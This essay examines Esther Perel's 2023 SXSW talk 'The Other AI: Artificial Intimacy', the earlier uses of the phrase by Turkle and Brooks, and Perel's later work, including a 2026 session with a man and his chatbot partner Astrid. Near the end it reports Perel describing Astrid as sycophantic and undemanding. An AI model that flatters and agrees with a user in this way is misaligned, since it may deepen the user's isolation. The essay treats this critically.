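# Esther Perel's 2023 SXSW talk "The Other AI: Artificial Intimacy"

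## The speaker, the occasion and the phrase

"The Other AI: Artificial Intimacy" is an hour-long talk that the psychotherapist Esther Perel gave on 11 March 2023 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly technology, film and music conference and festival in Austin, Texas. Perel argued that people should worry about a second "AI", artificial intimacy, as well as artificial intelligence. She meant contact that should feel close but does not, because attention, risk or a real other person is missing. In her view, technology encourages artificial intimacy by taking the friction out of dealing with people, and people who no longer face that friction lose the social skills that close relationships need.

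Friction here means the effort, disagreement, waiting and uncertainty involved in dealing with another person. Perel compares losing social skills to an unused muscle wasting away, hence the term "social atrophy".

### Perel's work and the idea behind the talk

Perel is a Belgian-American therapist who works mainly with couples. According to her website, she moved to New York after her psychology degree, studied with the family therapist Salvador Minuchin, and taught workshops for couples from different cultures, religions or races. In 2003 she published an article on "erotic intelligence" in the magazine *Psychotherapy Networker*. It was received well enough that she expanded it into her first book, *Mating in Captivity* (2006). Her 2013 TED talk on the same theme has had more than 20 million views.

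Her second book, *The State of Affairs* (2017), is about infidelity. The summary in Esther Perel's *Bestselling Books* presents affairs as destructive, but also as a source of information about what people want from love and marriage. That year she also started the podcast *Where Should We Begin?*, in which she holds one-off therapy sessions with anonymous volunteers who are not her patients. She opened the SXSW talk with "AI Esther", a chatbot that a stranger had trained on the podcast to imitate her. A second podcast, *How's Work?*, applies the same approach to colleagues and business partners. She therefore approached technology as a clinician with a very large audience. She draws on what people tell her, which helps her notice problems but is a poor way to find out how common they are.

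The talk rests on an idea from *Mating in Captivity*, Perel's book about why desire so often fades between people who love each other. In the opening chapter, which ReadingGroupGuides' *Mating In Captivity* reprints in part, Perel describes romantics, who conclude that love has died when passion cools and look for someone else, and realists, who think that passion inevitably cools and that adults put up with it. She sides with neither. She adopts the psychoanalyst Stephen Mitchell's view that people have separate needs for security, which includes permanence and reliability, and for novelty and change, which involve risk. These needs have different motives and tend to pull people in different directions, so a couple can satisfy one while neglecting the other.

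The passages quoted in The Marginalian's *The Central Paradox of Love* (2016), an essay on the book, show most clearly how that happens. Closeness grows through time and repetition. New lovers can throw themselves at each other safely because they are still strangers and don't have to work to maintain distance. Over the years they close that distance. They become predictable to each other, which they experience as trust, and desire, which Perel thinks depends on mystery and the chance to leap toward the other person, has less and less to sustain it. Perel therefore argues that some couples with sexual problems have too much closeness, although the common assumption is that they need more. She advises them to restore some distance by keeping up separate selves and leaving some things unrevealed, and to tolerate the insecurity that follows.

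This argument contains two claims, and the second carries over to the 2023 talk better than the first. The first is that desire needs some uncertainty. The second is that any connection requires separateness, because if two people merge completely, Perel writes, "there is no one to connect with". This applies quite directly to a chatbot that always agrees, or to a phone that lets its owner avoid whoever is in the room. The claim about desire concerned sex in long-term couples, and Perel does not argue in the book for extending it to friendship and ordinary sociability. She describes intimacy there as built through familiarity and repetition.

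Perel made the link with eroticism explicit at SXSW. According to Giddy's *Psychotherapist Esther Perel Reviews the Other AI*, a report of the talk on a sexual-health site, she told the audience that "friction is an important ingredient of eroticism", by which she meant vitality, curiosity and spontaneity as well as sex. In 2006 she argued that domestic comfort squeezed out uncertainty, and by 2023 she was saying the same of software. She has continued to link desire with technology since. The billing for *Two Decades of Mating in Captivity*, her session at SXSW London in June 2026, pairs the old question of whether desire could survive children and marriage with the same question about "our technologies".

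### The event and the recordings

The date comes from SXSW's (2023) photo gallery for the second day of the conference. Perel signed copies of *The State of Affairs* at the conference bookshop the next morning.

The talk has two titles. SXSW's video, *Esther Perel on The Other Ai* (2023), dated 31 March 2023, uses the shorter one, "The Other AI: Artificial Intimacy". The audio, Perel (2024), *The Other A.I.*, came out on the podcast *SXSW Sessions* on 4 March 2024, and its title continues "The Rise of Artificial Intimacy & What it Means for 'Us'". Someone who finds the podcast first could easily take it for a new talk from 2024, but SXSW had already used the longer title in the March 2023 gallery.

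According to the description attached to the podcast, the session was meant to be about "increasingly predictive technologies", whose endless suggestions of what to buy, whom to date, what to write and what to listen to next fool people into thinking they control an unknowable world. It adds that chasing certainty "has left us inflexible and socially atrophied". It does not mention companion chatbots. SXSW's listings, including *Esther Perel Book Signing* (2023), carry a notice that participants write the programme descriptions themselves, so the wording is probably Perel's own or her team's. The description suggests that her target was prediction and recommendation in general, with chatbots as the newest case.

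The talk was a featured session, though people often call it a keynote. SXSW uses "keynote" as a formal category and "featured session" for other prominent talks. When SXSW announced Perel for 2023, it listed her among the featured speakers and named Ryan Gellert, the chief executive of the clothing company Patagonia, as the keynote speaker. After the event, SXSW's *The Ultimate Gathering of Visionaries* (2023) listed Gellert, Priyanka Chopra Jonas, José Andrés, Tilda Swinton and NASA among the year's keynotes, and Perel among the highlights of the featured sessions.

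The obvious source of the confusion is the actual keynote she gave five years earlier. SXSWorld's *A Look Back* (2018) dates it to 9 March 2018 and adds that the conference named her Speaker of the Event for it. According to SXSW, she spoke about sexuality and dating and what they contribute to people's quality of life, and was invited back in later years because the talk was well received. One later appearance was SXSW's *Featured Speaker* session on what business leaders can learn from couples therapy. Visitors to the conference also use "keynote" loosely. Lorek (2023), who publishes the Texas technology site Silicon Hills News, called another of the 2023 featured sessions a "keynote address", and Safian-Demers (2023), in *SXSW 2023*, a write-up for the advertising agency VML, described a third in much the same way.

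### AI in March 2023

The session that Lorek called a keynote was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, in November 2022. The chatbot had reached a million users in a week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, discussed it on stage with the journalist Laurie Segall on 10 March, the day before Perel spoke. The SXSW (2023) schedule labels both this session and Perel's "Featured Session". Lorek thought conversational AI would shake up the economy as much as the internet had, and found it "freakier than HAL", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

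Axios headlined its coverage *AI dominates South by Southwest* (2023), and Safian-Demers noted that Web3 and the metaverse, the hot topics of the year before, had almost dropped out of conversation. Perel's title was a pun that relied on this setting. With so many sessions about artificial intelligence, everybody would know that "the other AI" meant something else. SXSW (2023) included her talk with Brockman's in its round-up of AI sessions, although much of the talk was about phones, dating apps and social media.

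AI companions, meaning chatbots designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, existed before ChatGPT, and apps such as Replika already had users. Interest had risen during the pandemic. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, the MIT professor Sherry Turkle recalled a *New York Times* reporter telling her that conversations with one supposedly empathic chatbot had spiked as the quarantine dragged on. In March 2023, people who wanted comfort from ChatGPT had to type, and spoken conversation with a convincing emotional tone was still to come. In her *Preface to the Tenth Anniversary Edition of Reclaiming Conversation*, Turkle describes demonstrating OpenAI's GPT-4o to her old classmates in June 2024, days after its release, and says its voice would catch in a way that sounded like concern.

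### Who used the phrase before Perel

Turkle is also the most important earlier user of the phrase "artificial intimacy". She trained in sociology and psychology and has spent her career studying how people relate to computers. In her 2014 essay for Edge's collection *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?*, she was still writing about "artificial companionship". She had noticed that people who asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to find a friend soon imagined Siri as the friend, one who would never be angry and whom they could never disappoint. She described this as friendship without mutuality.

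Four years later, Turkle (2018), in *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, an essay for the *New York Times*, wrote that science had first presented people with artificial intelligence and now offered artificial intimacy, "yet another form of A.I." The play on the initials was in print more than four years before Perel's talk. Turkle used the phrase for empathy that a machine performs without the human experience behind it. A machine can perform empathy in a conversation about someone's mother or child, but it has never had a mother or a child and has no body that could fall ill or die, so whatever it offers on these subjects belongs to "the realm of the as-if". She has used the phrase in this sense ever since. Turkle (2023), *Artificial Intimacy*, the abstract of a Harvard lecture from November 2023, is about the "pretend empathy" of chatbots that act as therapists, companions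 and lovers. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, discusses Turkle's new book of that title, subtitled *Who We Become When We Talk to Machines*.

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, had already used the phrase as a book title. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Brooks (2021) looked at how existing AI systems learn and exploit human social needs. For him, an "artificial intimacy" is a kind of technology, and he sorted these technologies into three types in an article published alongside the book, *Sex bots, virtual friends, VR lovers* (Brooks, 2021). "Digital lovers" include sex robots and virtual-reality pornography. "Algorithmic matchmakers" are dating apps, as well as social media platforms to the extent that they match people with friends. "Virtual friends" range from Alexa to therapy apps and girlfriend chatbots.

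Brooks also borrows a definition of intimacy from the psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron, who held that a person becomes intimate with someone by taking them into their own sense of self. The Arons had pairs of strangers ask each other 36 questions that began harmlessly and grew very personal, and these pairs ended up much closer than pairs who stuck to small talk. Brooks reasoned that if escalating disclosure produces this closeness, a program that has learned which questions to ask might set off the same process. Turkle thinks intimacy requires a partner who has lived a life, whereas Brooks thinks much of it happens in the user's mind and a machine may be able to bring it about.

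The contrast in Perel's title also appeared on the cover of Brooks's book, in an endorsement from the AI researcher Toby Walsh. He wrote that the AI to fear is artificial intimacy, not artificial intelligence. Brooks reproduces the cover in a set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intimacy*, and the cover file is dated March 2021, two years before Perel's talk. It is unclear whether she knew of any of this. The reports in Giddy and Women's Agenda (*The perils of the other 'AI'*) mention neither Turkle nor Brooks, and two people can easily come up with the same pun. The description of Perel on her website as "one of the first" to engage the public on what technology gives to relationships and takes from them is generous, since Turkle's *Alone Together*, subtitled *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*, came out in 2011.

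Perel gave the phrase a different meaning. In Giddy's report, she defines artificial intimacy as what happens when "people supposedly are with each other but are not present", so both parties can be human. Two people at dinner, each half-reading a phone, are a central case for her. Turkle treats that as a different problem, the "flight from conversation" of her earlier book *Reclaiming Conversation*, and reserves "artificial intimacy" for machines that pretend to care. Brooks might apply the phrase to the social media app on the phone, but hardly to the dinner. All three would apply it to someone confiding in a chatbot every night, Turkle because the empathy is fake, Brooks because the chatbot is a virtual friend, and Perel because no other person is there.

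Perel and Turkle have similar views on friction. Nine months after the SXSW talk, in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Turkle said people had told her they like chatbot friendship because it has "no friction, no second-guessing, no ambivalence", and she objected to the contempt for those things. But the two mean different things by "artificial intimacy", which matters for testing Perel's thesis. A study of chatbot users bears directly on Turkle's claim but only partly on Perel's, because in 2023 Perel mostly had in mind what happens between people.

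## What Perel argued

### AI Esther

Perel learned of AI Esther from a friend's message about Alex Furmansky, who had made the chatbot to help him through a breakup with his girlfriend. Because the podcast sessions he used are all one-offs, AI Esther had many examples of how Perel responds to people she has just met, but none of how she works with a couple over a year.

Perel told the audience that Furmansky thought the chatbot imitating her was better than the original. In remarks quoted by Women's Agenda, she said that it was knowledgeable, while she is often forgetful, that nothing from an earlier session or its own past could distract it, and that it was always available. This is weak evidence that such a program helps anyone, because it is one man's opinion after a breakup, relayed by the therapist he was comparing it with. The list is convincing as an account of what a user might like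 about the chatbot, since therapists do forget things and are not always available.

Perel said she was mostly fascinated. She was also partly flattered, and joked that she hadn't imagined immortality would "come in the form of a machine". But she felt plagiarised too, and was "deeply concerned about the clinical and ethical implications". Neither Women's Agenda nor Giddy reports which implications she meant, but an obvious one is that nobody is responsible for the advice or would notice if the user were in danger.

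Perel granted that AI Esther's answers were impressive and used all the right words, but she found them generic. She worried more about how AI affects "our relationships with humans". Better software can fix generic answers, for instance by remembering the user, but it makes the harm to relationships worse if people come to prefer the chatbot to each other.

Perel began the hour with AI Esther and ended it with a passage about the body. Giddy and Women's Agenda quote many of the same lines from the middle in different orders, so the steps below follow the argument's logic, which may not be the order in which she spoke.

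### Accepting distracted attention

Perel's argument starts with the attention people give each other in person. "We have come to accept distracted attention as enough," she said, "and it is not." People could always ignore each other, behind a newspaper for example, so her claim depends on the norm having changed, and she thinks it has. The line that SXSW chose for its recap describes artificial intimacy as "full of disrupted connections that have become normalized and socially acceptable". Once nearly everyone glances at a phone in mid-conversation, most people who mind put up with it rather than make a fuss.

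Perel gave her best account of why half-attention matters in a 2024 conversation with Brené Brown, an author who researches vulnerability, recorded at SXSW for Brown's podcast Unlocking Us. Perel said that listening shapes what the other person will tell. If that's right, a distracted listener misses some of what is said, and the speaker, noticing the distraction, also holds back the difficult part. Both may think the conversation went fine, since neither finds out what it could have been.

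Perel linked this to loneliness, which she said "masks itself as hyperconnectivity". Someone can get messages and reactions all day and still have nobody who listens properly, and the activity hides this from their friends and perhaps from themselves. Counting contacts can't show whether Perel is right, because an empty contact list suggests loneliness and, on this view, a full one may too. A more concrete version, which researchers could at least ask people about, appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy* (2023), the page for a podcast she recorded that August. A person may have a thousand virtual friends and still struggle to find someone to pick up a package while they're away.

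Perel also thought that constant connection changes how people judge themselves. They endlessly compare themselves with the "curated, filtered imagery" they see, and their self-esteem comes to depend on the counts of likes, comments and views that platforms display. Sending a like takes almost no effort, so it is very weak evidence that the sender cares, and someone who relies on likes will need a lot of them.

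According to Giddy, the talk linked being online all the time to anxiety and depression in girls, and to isolation and weaker social skills in boys. Giddy refers to studies without naming any. The talk's argument doesn't need nearly so strong a claim, since people could feel lonely with a distracted friend even if depression rates had never changed.

### The still-face experiment

Perel told Brown that at SXSW the year before she had shown a two-minute video of the still-face experiment by Edward Tronick, a developmental psychologist who studies infants. Neither Giddy nor Women's Agenda mentions the video, so it is unclear when in the hour she showed it. In 2024 she used it to illustrate what happens when one person stops paying attention.

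As Perel described it, a mother first plays with her child as usual. The researchers then tell her to hold a still face, so she stays where she is but stops responding. The child smiles, reaches out and tries to get her back. By Perel's account, the child loses its composure completely within about 30 seconds. When the mother starts responding again, the child does too. The design is clever because the mother stays there throughout, so her leaving can't be what upsets the child.

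The experiment on infants fits Perel's argument that someone can be present and absent at once, but it supports her claim about adults and phones only by analogy. A baby depends on its caregiver's face for comfort and safety, and can't ask what is going on or find someone else. An adult whose partner checks a message can usually guess the reason, and can complain or wait. The partner also rarely goes completely blank. They look up, say "uh-huh" and drift off again. Many adults find this hurtful, but the experiment can't show how hurtful it is or whether the effect lasts.

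Another, more awkward mismatch is that the baby protests, whereas Perel complains that adults have stopped protesting. To connect the two, she needs a further claim, that people who meet enough still faces get used to them. A short video in which the child recovers once the mother responds is not evidence for or against that claim.

In the 2024 conversation, Brown called the phone a "vulnerability shield". Perel agreed that it is one "on occasion" and added that it also holds back the other person's vulnerability. In Giddy's and Women's Agenda's accounts of the 2023 talk, she speaks of attention, friction and social muscles, but not of vulnerability.

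### Friction and the social muscles

Perel then turned from people who are together while one of them isn't paying attention to tools that spare people from dealing with each other at all. She feared that technology was "smoothing life's edges to the point of flatness". She said that "de-risking and automating life" takes the errors out of intimacy and weakens "the social muscles" people need for relationships.

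The muscles are abilities such as sitting through a silence, disagreeing without walking out, or taking a rejection reasonably well. People tend to learn these in situations they wouldn't have chosen, and a tool that lets them skip those situations also takes away the practice. Perel's clearest example, again from 2024, is that people standing in a queue develop social skills by making small talk with strangers. As those skills weaken, people take refuge in their phones and get even less practice, so if she is right, a small loss of skill could lead to a larger one.

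The comparison with muscles works better for adults who once had these skills than for teenagers who never acquired them, for whom "atrophy" is the wrong word. That matters because, according to Giddy, Perel thought artificial intimacy affected young adults most, especially boys and men. Someone who never learned the skills has to start from the beginning, whereas an adult who is out of practice may recover quickly.

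Perel also values friction because it helps people learn about themselves. When people truly meet someone else, she said, they also meet "new parts of who we are". This requires a partner who can surprise them. The advertising agency Wunderman Thompson quotes her as saying that the focus on optimisation has "optimized away our ability to be present, to be surprised".

Perel's example of optimisation was a man who spent more time trying to "crack the algorithm" of his dating app than he spent on dates. This doesn't quite illustrate a life without friction, because outwitting an app takes a lot of work. The man put his effort into improving his options, where nobody could turn him down to his face, and he presumably got better at using the app but not at dating.

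Perel compared AI's appeal to that of junk food. Other people, she said, "are not automatically available to soothe you", and a product that always is will find a huge market, as fast food did long before its consequences became clear. The comparison captures the delay between pleasure and harm, and the commercial interest in selling more. However, it assumes that comfort from a chatbot is the emotional equivalent of empty calories, which is disputed. Even if it is, that comfort may still help someone who has no other, just as fast food feeds someone who has nothing else to eat.

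Perel's August 2023 podcast addressed that objection by asking whether an AI therapist is better than none. According to the Center for Humane Technology's summary, many clients are pleased and believe they have had breakthroughs, but they may have lowered their expectations to match what the technology can provide. That may be true of some of them. But if satisfied users have merely lowered their standards and dissatisfied users have recognized the product's limits, no user's opinion could count against Perel. She would need some other measure, such as whether users see more or less of their friends six months later.

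By September, Perel (2023) had extended the argument well beyond couples in *The Other AI*, a seminar for therapists. According to its description, people who no longer meet friction become unable to handle disagreement, which increases polarisation. This claim goes far beyond the example of a man and his dating app, and many other things could make people disagree more bitterly.

Women's Agenda reports that Perel acknowledged technology's conveniences and uses some of them herself, such as alerts and calendar updates. A reminder that gets someone to dinner with a friend on time removes a nuisance and probably helps the friendship. So she needs a way to tell a nuisance from useful friction, and neither report of the talk contains one. A reasonable test might be whether the difficulty involves another person. People learn little from forgetting an appointment but might learn something from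 apologising for it. Dating apps would still be a hard case, since they spare people the fear of approaching a stranger but also lead to dates in person.

### From distraction to imitation

The still-face video supports Perel's complaint about the phone at dinner, but not her argument about AI Esther. The mother in Tronick's video is present but doesn't respond, much like someone looking at a phone during dinner. A chatbot always responds with attention, or something that looks like it, but no person is there. Someone who has often been ignored by other people might well find AI Esther a relief.

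Distraction by phones and imitation of intimacy by chatbots call for different remedies. Putting phones in a drawer at dinner doesn't address one partner's nightly conversations with a chatbot, and a ban on AI companions wouldn't keep a couple off their phones at dinner. Evidence that one harms people also doesn't show that the other does.

According to Wunderman Thompson, Perel said early in the talk that "digitally facilitated connections are now lowering our expectations of intimacy between humans". On this account, people get used to half-attention from each other, and then a chatbot looks good by comparison. But her description of AI Esther suggests the opposite danger, that people who get used to a perfect memory and constant availability will expect too much of humans, whereas lower expectations would make them easier to satisfy.

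The two can fit together if people come to expect more convenience and less depth from others. This is probably the most charitable reading of Perel, and it is consistent with her later language. In a *Vanity Fair* profile quoted in Elezea's *In the Age of AI, Esther Perel's Relationship Counseling Is More Necessary* (2026), one of her words for a man's relationship with a chatbot is "undemanding".

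Avoidance seems a stronger connection. Checking a phone during an awkward pause and confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend are both ways to escape an uncomfortable moment with another person, though the first lasts seconds and the second may go on for months. On this account, the underlying cause is the habit of escaping, which the devices make easy. This can also be tested, since people who reach for their phones whenever a conversation gets difficult should then take to chatbots more readily than others, even if their friends are attentive.

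Perel's own material doesn't settle whether artificial intimacy leads people to avoid intimacy or the reverse. Giddy reports avoidance as a direct result of artificial intimacy, while in the description of Perel's seminar, people withdraw because uncertainty makes them anxious. Both could be true, but then it would be hard to tell how much the technology is to blame. The AI Esther example doesn't help settle this, because Furmansky had just lost a girlfriend and nothing in Perel's story suggests that he was avoiding people.

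### Choices that carry grief

Perel also doubted that technology could give people the kind of help they wanted. She described several relationship dilemmas and said none had an easy answer. Many of life's challenges, she said, are "paradoxes that we manage" rather than problems to solve. The competing needs for security and novelty in *Mating in Captivity* are an example, because a couple can't settle them once and for all. Other dilemmas force a choice that involves loss either way, as when a person must give up one possible life to leave a marriage or another to stay. Perel calls this loss grief, and she thinks screens give people the false impression that they can make choices without it.

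Perel described the mechanism only in general terms. An app that always has another match to offer might let its user put off giving anyone up, and someone who follows a chatbot's verdict might feel that the decision wasn't quite theirs. Both are plausible ways to avoid grief for a while. She was less convincing when she said that people who try to reduce complex issues to "zeros and ones" become more black and white themselves. Storing data in binary doesn't make a computer's answers binary, and chatbots, if anything, set out both sides too often. AI Esther learned from her podcast, so it could presumably have produced the line about paradoxes itself, though only the user would have to live with the decision.

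Perel's dislike of single answers makes her own term, "artificial intimacy", harder to defend. She told the audience that polyamory, platonic co-parenting and "situationships" (romantic involvements without an agreed status) each need a different definition of intimacy. If so, someone might reasonably ask why a man's relationship with his chatbot shouldn't have its own definition too.

### The body

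Perel answered, "Intimacy is embodied. AI Esther is not." She closed by reminding the audience that they had known intimacy since the womb. She said they had mastered "the language of the body", which includes touch, smell and eye contact, in the year and a half before their first word, and she told them not to forget that they were alive.

Perel infers what intimacy is from how it begins, and that inference isn't secure. Babies surely learn closeness through the body before they have words, but some adults have fallen in love by letter. The strangers in the Arons' experiment were all physically together, so only what they told each other can explain why some pairs ended up closer. Still, much intimacy does require a body, including sex and holding someone who is crying. Perel's claim is well supported if she means that a chatbot leaves all of that out, but she needs a further argument to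 show that what remains isn't intimacy.

Neither a letter nor AI Esther has a body, but the person who wrote the letter does. That person can be tired or ill, has other things to do, and might turn up at the door. If this is the difference Perel meant, she is close to Turkle's view of machine empathy and has a clear reason to treat AI Esther differently from a friend on the telephone. It doesn't apply to the couple at dinner, who both have bodies, although one of them isn't listening.

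## How the talk was reported and what Perel did with the idea

### Coverage in 2023

Reports gave quite different impressions of the talk. Giddy concentrated on distraction and eroticism and didn't mention AI Esther. Women's Agenda, an Australian news site for women, told the AI Esther story at length and made friction its main theme. Its article came out a few weeks after the talk, when excerpts were "doing the rounds online".

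Both articles are friendly summaries. Neither discusses what evidence Perel has or quotes anyone who disagrees with her, and the rest of the reception was similar. Large news outlets seem to have given the talk little attention, and published criticism of it is hard to find. The lack of criticism doesn't show that her argument is sound, since the people most likely to object, such as the makers of companion apps, had no particular reason to answer a therapist's conference talk.

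The advertising agency Wunderman Thompson used the talk to promote a trend report called "The age of re-enchantment". The agency thought its survey supported Perel, because 85% of respondents agreed that people "seem to have less time for each other these days" and 56% agreed that there was no sense of community any more. But these answers only show that people believe connection has declined, which they might have said in any decade. The agency also listed businesses that were responding, including one that runs guided conversations between strangers and supermarkets with checkouts for customers who like to chat, which the Dutch chain Jumbo had in 125 shops. These checkouts fit Perel's argument, because she thinks people practise small talk in queues. She might have liked the agency's pitch to brands less, since she complained in the talk that intimacy was becoming "a flat commercialized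 process".

The conference's own summary was the least accurate. In its round-up of AI sessions, SXSW wrote that Perel had explored connections with AI that would provide "a new level of companionship and emotional support", which is nearly the opposite of her warning. The same page also quotes her line about disrupted connections, which is hard to reconcile with that summary. Perhaps the writer took the story of AI Esther comforting its maker as a recommendation, or made the talk fit a round-up that was mostly about AI's potential.

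The reports also disagree about her exact words. In the passage on the grief that comes with every choice, Giddy quotes her as warning of "the siren song of our screens", while Women's Agenda has "the silent promise of our screens". Giddy is probably right. SXSW's video description also uses the image of a siren, "siren" and "silent" sound alike, and Women's Agenda prints what looks like another mishearing, "brought edges", in a sentence about smoothing things. The difference matters little, since the point about grief is the same in both.

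A more important difference concerns what Perel said about optimisation. Wunderman Thompson quotes her as saying that the focus on it had "optimized away" people's ability to be present. Giddy paraphrases her as saying that it "has not optimized" that ability, which only means that technology failed to help. Women's Agenda writes that it "harmed" the ability, so Perel very likely made the stronger claim.

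### Loneliness in company

Perel kept using the phrase "artificial intimacy" after the talk. In August 2023 she discussed it with Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, on the podcast that also covered AI therapists and their clients' lowered expectations. The Center's summary includes a proposal missing from reports of the SXSW talk, that companies could design products to bring people together in person, for instance by helping a group form online and then meet. Such products wouldn't be hard to build, but a company paid for the time people spend on its app loses money when they go out.

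A dating app has less of this problem, since its customers expect to meet someone. According to Esther Perel's website, she has worked with Hinge on ten prompts meant to move daters past "artificial small talk". The wording is a little odd because Perel defends small talk in queues, although people in a queue aren't deciding whether they want a second date.

Perel described artificial intimacy more clearly when she talked to Brené Brown on Unlocking Us in March 2024. She called it a set of "pseudo experiences" that should feel real but don't, such as telling someone about a deeply personal matter and hearing "uh-huh" in reply. She compared this to ambiguous loss, Pauline Boss's term for a loss that people struggle to grieve because it is unclear whether the other person is gone. Someone who has disappeared is physically absent but still on their family's mind, while someone with Alzheimer's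 may be in the room but emotionally absent. A partner absorbed in a phone is also present but emotionally absent, though this is a much milder case.

The comparison helps explain why people find it hard to complain about this kind of loneliness, since nobody has left. But it exaggerates the loss, because the partner can put the phone down and listen again. It also fits chatbots badly, because someone who confides in AI Esther hasn't lost anybody, except perhaps a friend they would otherwise have called.

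Perel also reused her line about a thousand virtual friends, this time with nobody to feed the cat, and Brown included it in her introduction. The line describes a lack of practical help, whereas the "uh-huh" example describes a lack of attention. Someone whose devoted friends all live abroad may have good listeners but nobody to feed the cat, and the reverse is also possible, so a researcher would have to ask about the two problems separately.

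Perel blamed technology less in this conversation than in the 2023 talk. She named individualism, secularisation and capitalism as causes of modern isolation, and said people must now answer alone the large questions that religion and community used to answer for them. She pointed out that phones were keeping families in touch with relatives in dire circumstances. She wondered whether there really was a mental health crisis or just a normal response to a crisis, whereas in 2023 she had spoken of "a growing mental health crisis" as a fact. This makes her account more believable, but gives less reason to expect that putting phones away would cure the loneliness.

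Perel also blamed the pandemic. In an interview that spring, Katie Couric Media's *Esther Perel Says to Beware of AI*, she said people had come out of it "more socially atrophied", into a life where they needn't leave home to eat, work or exercise. She agreed that artificial intimacy had helped inspire her American tour that April. She had spent two years lecturing to a green dot on a screen, imagining laughter she couldn't hear, and now wanted people to breathe the same air. An evening with 3,000 strangers is quite different from the intimacy of *Mating in Captivity*, which grows through familiarity. Her dating advice in the same interview seems more useful. She suggested bringing a date to something one already does with friends, so that looking for a partner doesn't take time away from them.

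### The session with Astrid

In 2026, Perel's main example became a couples session with a young man and Astrid, a chatbot he had partly programmed. She held the session in her podcast episode *My AI Loves Me Better Than Anyone Ever Could* (Perel, 2026). The podcast site Metacast dates the episode 16 March, but it had probably come out by 28 February, when the Australian broadcaster ABC discussed the session in All in the Mind's *Couples therapy with an AI partner?* (2026).

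The man was a data scientist who worked with machine learning, and he said he understood how such programs work. A couple of weeks earlier, he had set out to build a personal assistant to help him move to another country. Astrid began calling him "partner", at first meaning a business partner, and he fell in love. His earlier relationship had lasted eight years, half of them long-distance, and he never learned why it ended. He now talked to Astrid more or less from when he woke up until he went to sleep. He said he missed lying down together to watch Netflix.

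Perel told him his feelings were "as real as they come", but she distinguished love as a feeling from love as an encounter with another person, who has a body and a separate inner life, and to whom one owes something. He asked whether a relationship with an AI had to meet the standards of a human one, and she agreed that it didn't. This partly answers the objection that her tolerance for many kinds of intimacy should extend to chatbots, because she could let him call it love and still tell him what it lacked.

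Astrid replied to Perel's questions in voice messages, and one of its own questions came from her first book, *Mating in Captivity*. Astrid asked, if desire needs distance and a chatbot and a man can never fully close theirs, "is our distance a gift, or a grief, or somehow both?" Perel answered that she hoped the man would one day crave touch enough to want a person beside him, which doesn't really answer the question. *Mating in Captivity* suggests a better reply. In the book, distance keeps desire alive because the other person has a separate self, and a chatbot doesn't gain a separate self by lacking a body.

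He had noticed the problem too. He wanted to find some "otherness" in Astrid, so he gave it tools to explore the internet, and it reported back on knitting patterns and traditional Sami singing. These reports may have surprised him, which a mirror can't do, but he had set the chatbot up to have its own interests because he wanted a partner who had them.

Perel called Astrid "so undemanding and so sycophantic" that no human could compete. "Sycophantic" refers to a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. "Undemanding" isn't entirely accurate, because the man said that Astrid told him to get on with tasks and that he did them, partly because he felt he couldn't let it down. He also worried that deleting it would be unfair. But Astrid didn't need looking after and would never be too tired to listen, and its demands were mostly the ones he had wanted an assistant to make.

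The session affected Perel herself. She told Gwyneth Paltrow on the Goop podcast that she had begun by calling Astrid "it", moved on to "her", and finally addressed it as "you" (Thomason, *Esther Perel on AI Intimacy*). During the session she asked the man whether Astrid was doing better than she was. At the end of the episode, after saying that no conversation with her could match something so soothing, she said, "I was jealous." In 2023 she had found AI Esther's answers generic, but she did not make that complaint about Astrid, and at one point told the man that Astrid was "absolutely correct". A sceptic could fairly say that she strengthened the illusion by interviewing and thanking the chatbot, though the man might not have spoken so openly to a therapist who refused to do so.

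On 14 March 2026 she brought the session to SXSW, with Spike Jonze as her guest. Jonze directed *Her*, a 2013 film about a man in love with an operating system. The programme entry, SXSW's *Love, Loneliness and AI with Esther Perel and Spike Jonze* (2026), promised a discussion of what happens "when technology begins to meet us emotionally". It does not mention distracted humans, the main subject of the 2023 talk.

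Her account of cause and effect also became clearer. She told *Vanity Fair*, in the profile that Elezea quotes, that people who turn to an AI are already isolated, mostly at home and living in their phones. The danger is that the chatbot then makes real relationships "feel way too difficult by comparison". On this view, chatbots help to prolong the isolation that phones help to create, which links the two halves of the 2023 talk better than anything in the reports of it.

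It is impossible to tell from the man's case whether she is right. He described himself as unsociable before Astrid and said he had been trying to go out more, though he found it disappointing. In the episode, Perel warns him that he "will become" more isolated. In Thomason's article, Perel recalls telling him that Astrid "has also made you more isolated". She may have said both, since the session lasted two hours and the episode about one, but a couple of weeks is too short to establish that Astrid had already made him more isolated.

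She also became less categorical about the body. In 2023 she objected that intimacy is embodied and AI Esther had no body. On the ABC programme, in remarks quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *The rise of AI-human intimacy in therapy*, she said, "Everything will change when the AIs have senses and a body." If so, part of her objection applies only to current technology, and a good enough robot could remove it. Her objection about otherness should last longer, because the robot would still have no life apart from its user unless someone gave it one.

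### Transitional objects

When asked on the same programme whether she would tell clients to avoid such relationships, Perel said, "You don't start there." She would first ask whether they had friends, got out of the house and mattered to anyone. According to the notes to All in the Mind, she also suggested that people might do better to think of AI companions as "transitional objects".

The term comes from Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and psychoanalyst, who introduced it in the early 1950s. His standard example is the blanket or soft toy that a small child can't sleep without. It is a real object, but the child has also given it a private meaning, and it comforts the child while the mother is away. Winnicott thought adults should respect that meaning and not press the child about whether it is real or imagined. Nobody has to take the object away, because it stops mattering as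 the child's interests gradually widen.

With this idea, Perel could accept the man's attachment to Astrid and ask where it was leading, rather than indulge his illusion or attack it. She made a similar comparison on the Goop podcast, saying that children practise on a teddy bear and adults can practise on an AI, but that a tool that becomes a replacement will isolate them. The film *Lars and the Real Girl* had come up as an example in her 2023 conversation with Harris. In it, a lonely man introduces a life-size doll as his girlfriend, the town plays along, and he eventually lets the doll go and grows close to a colleague.

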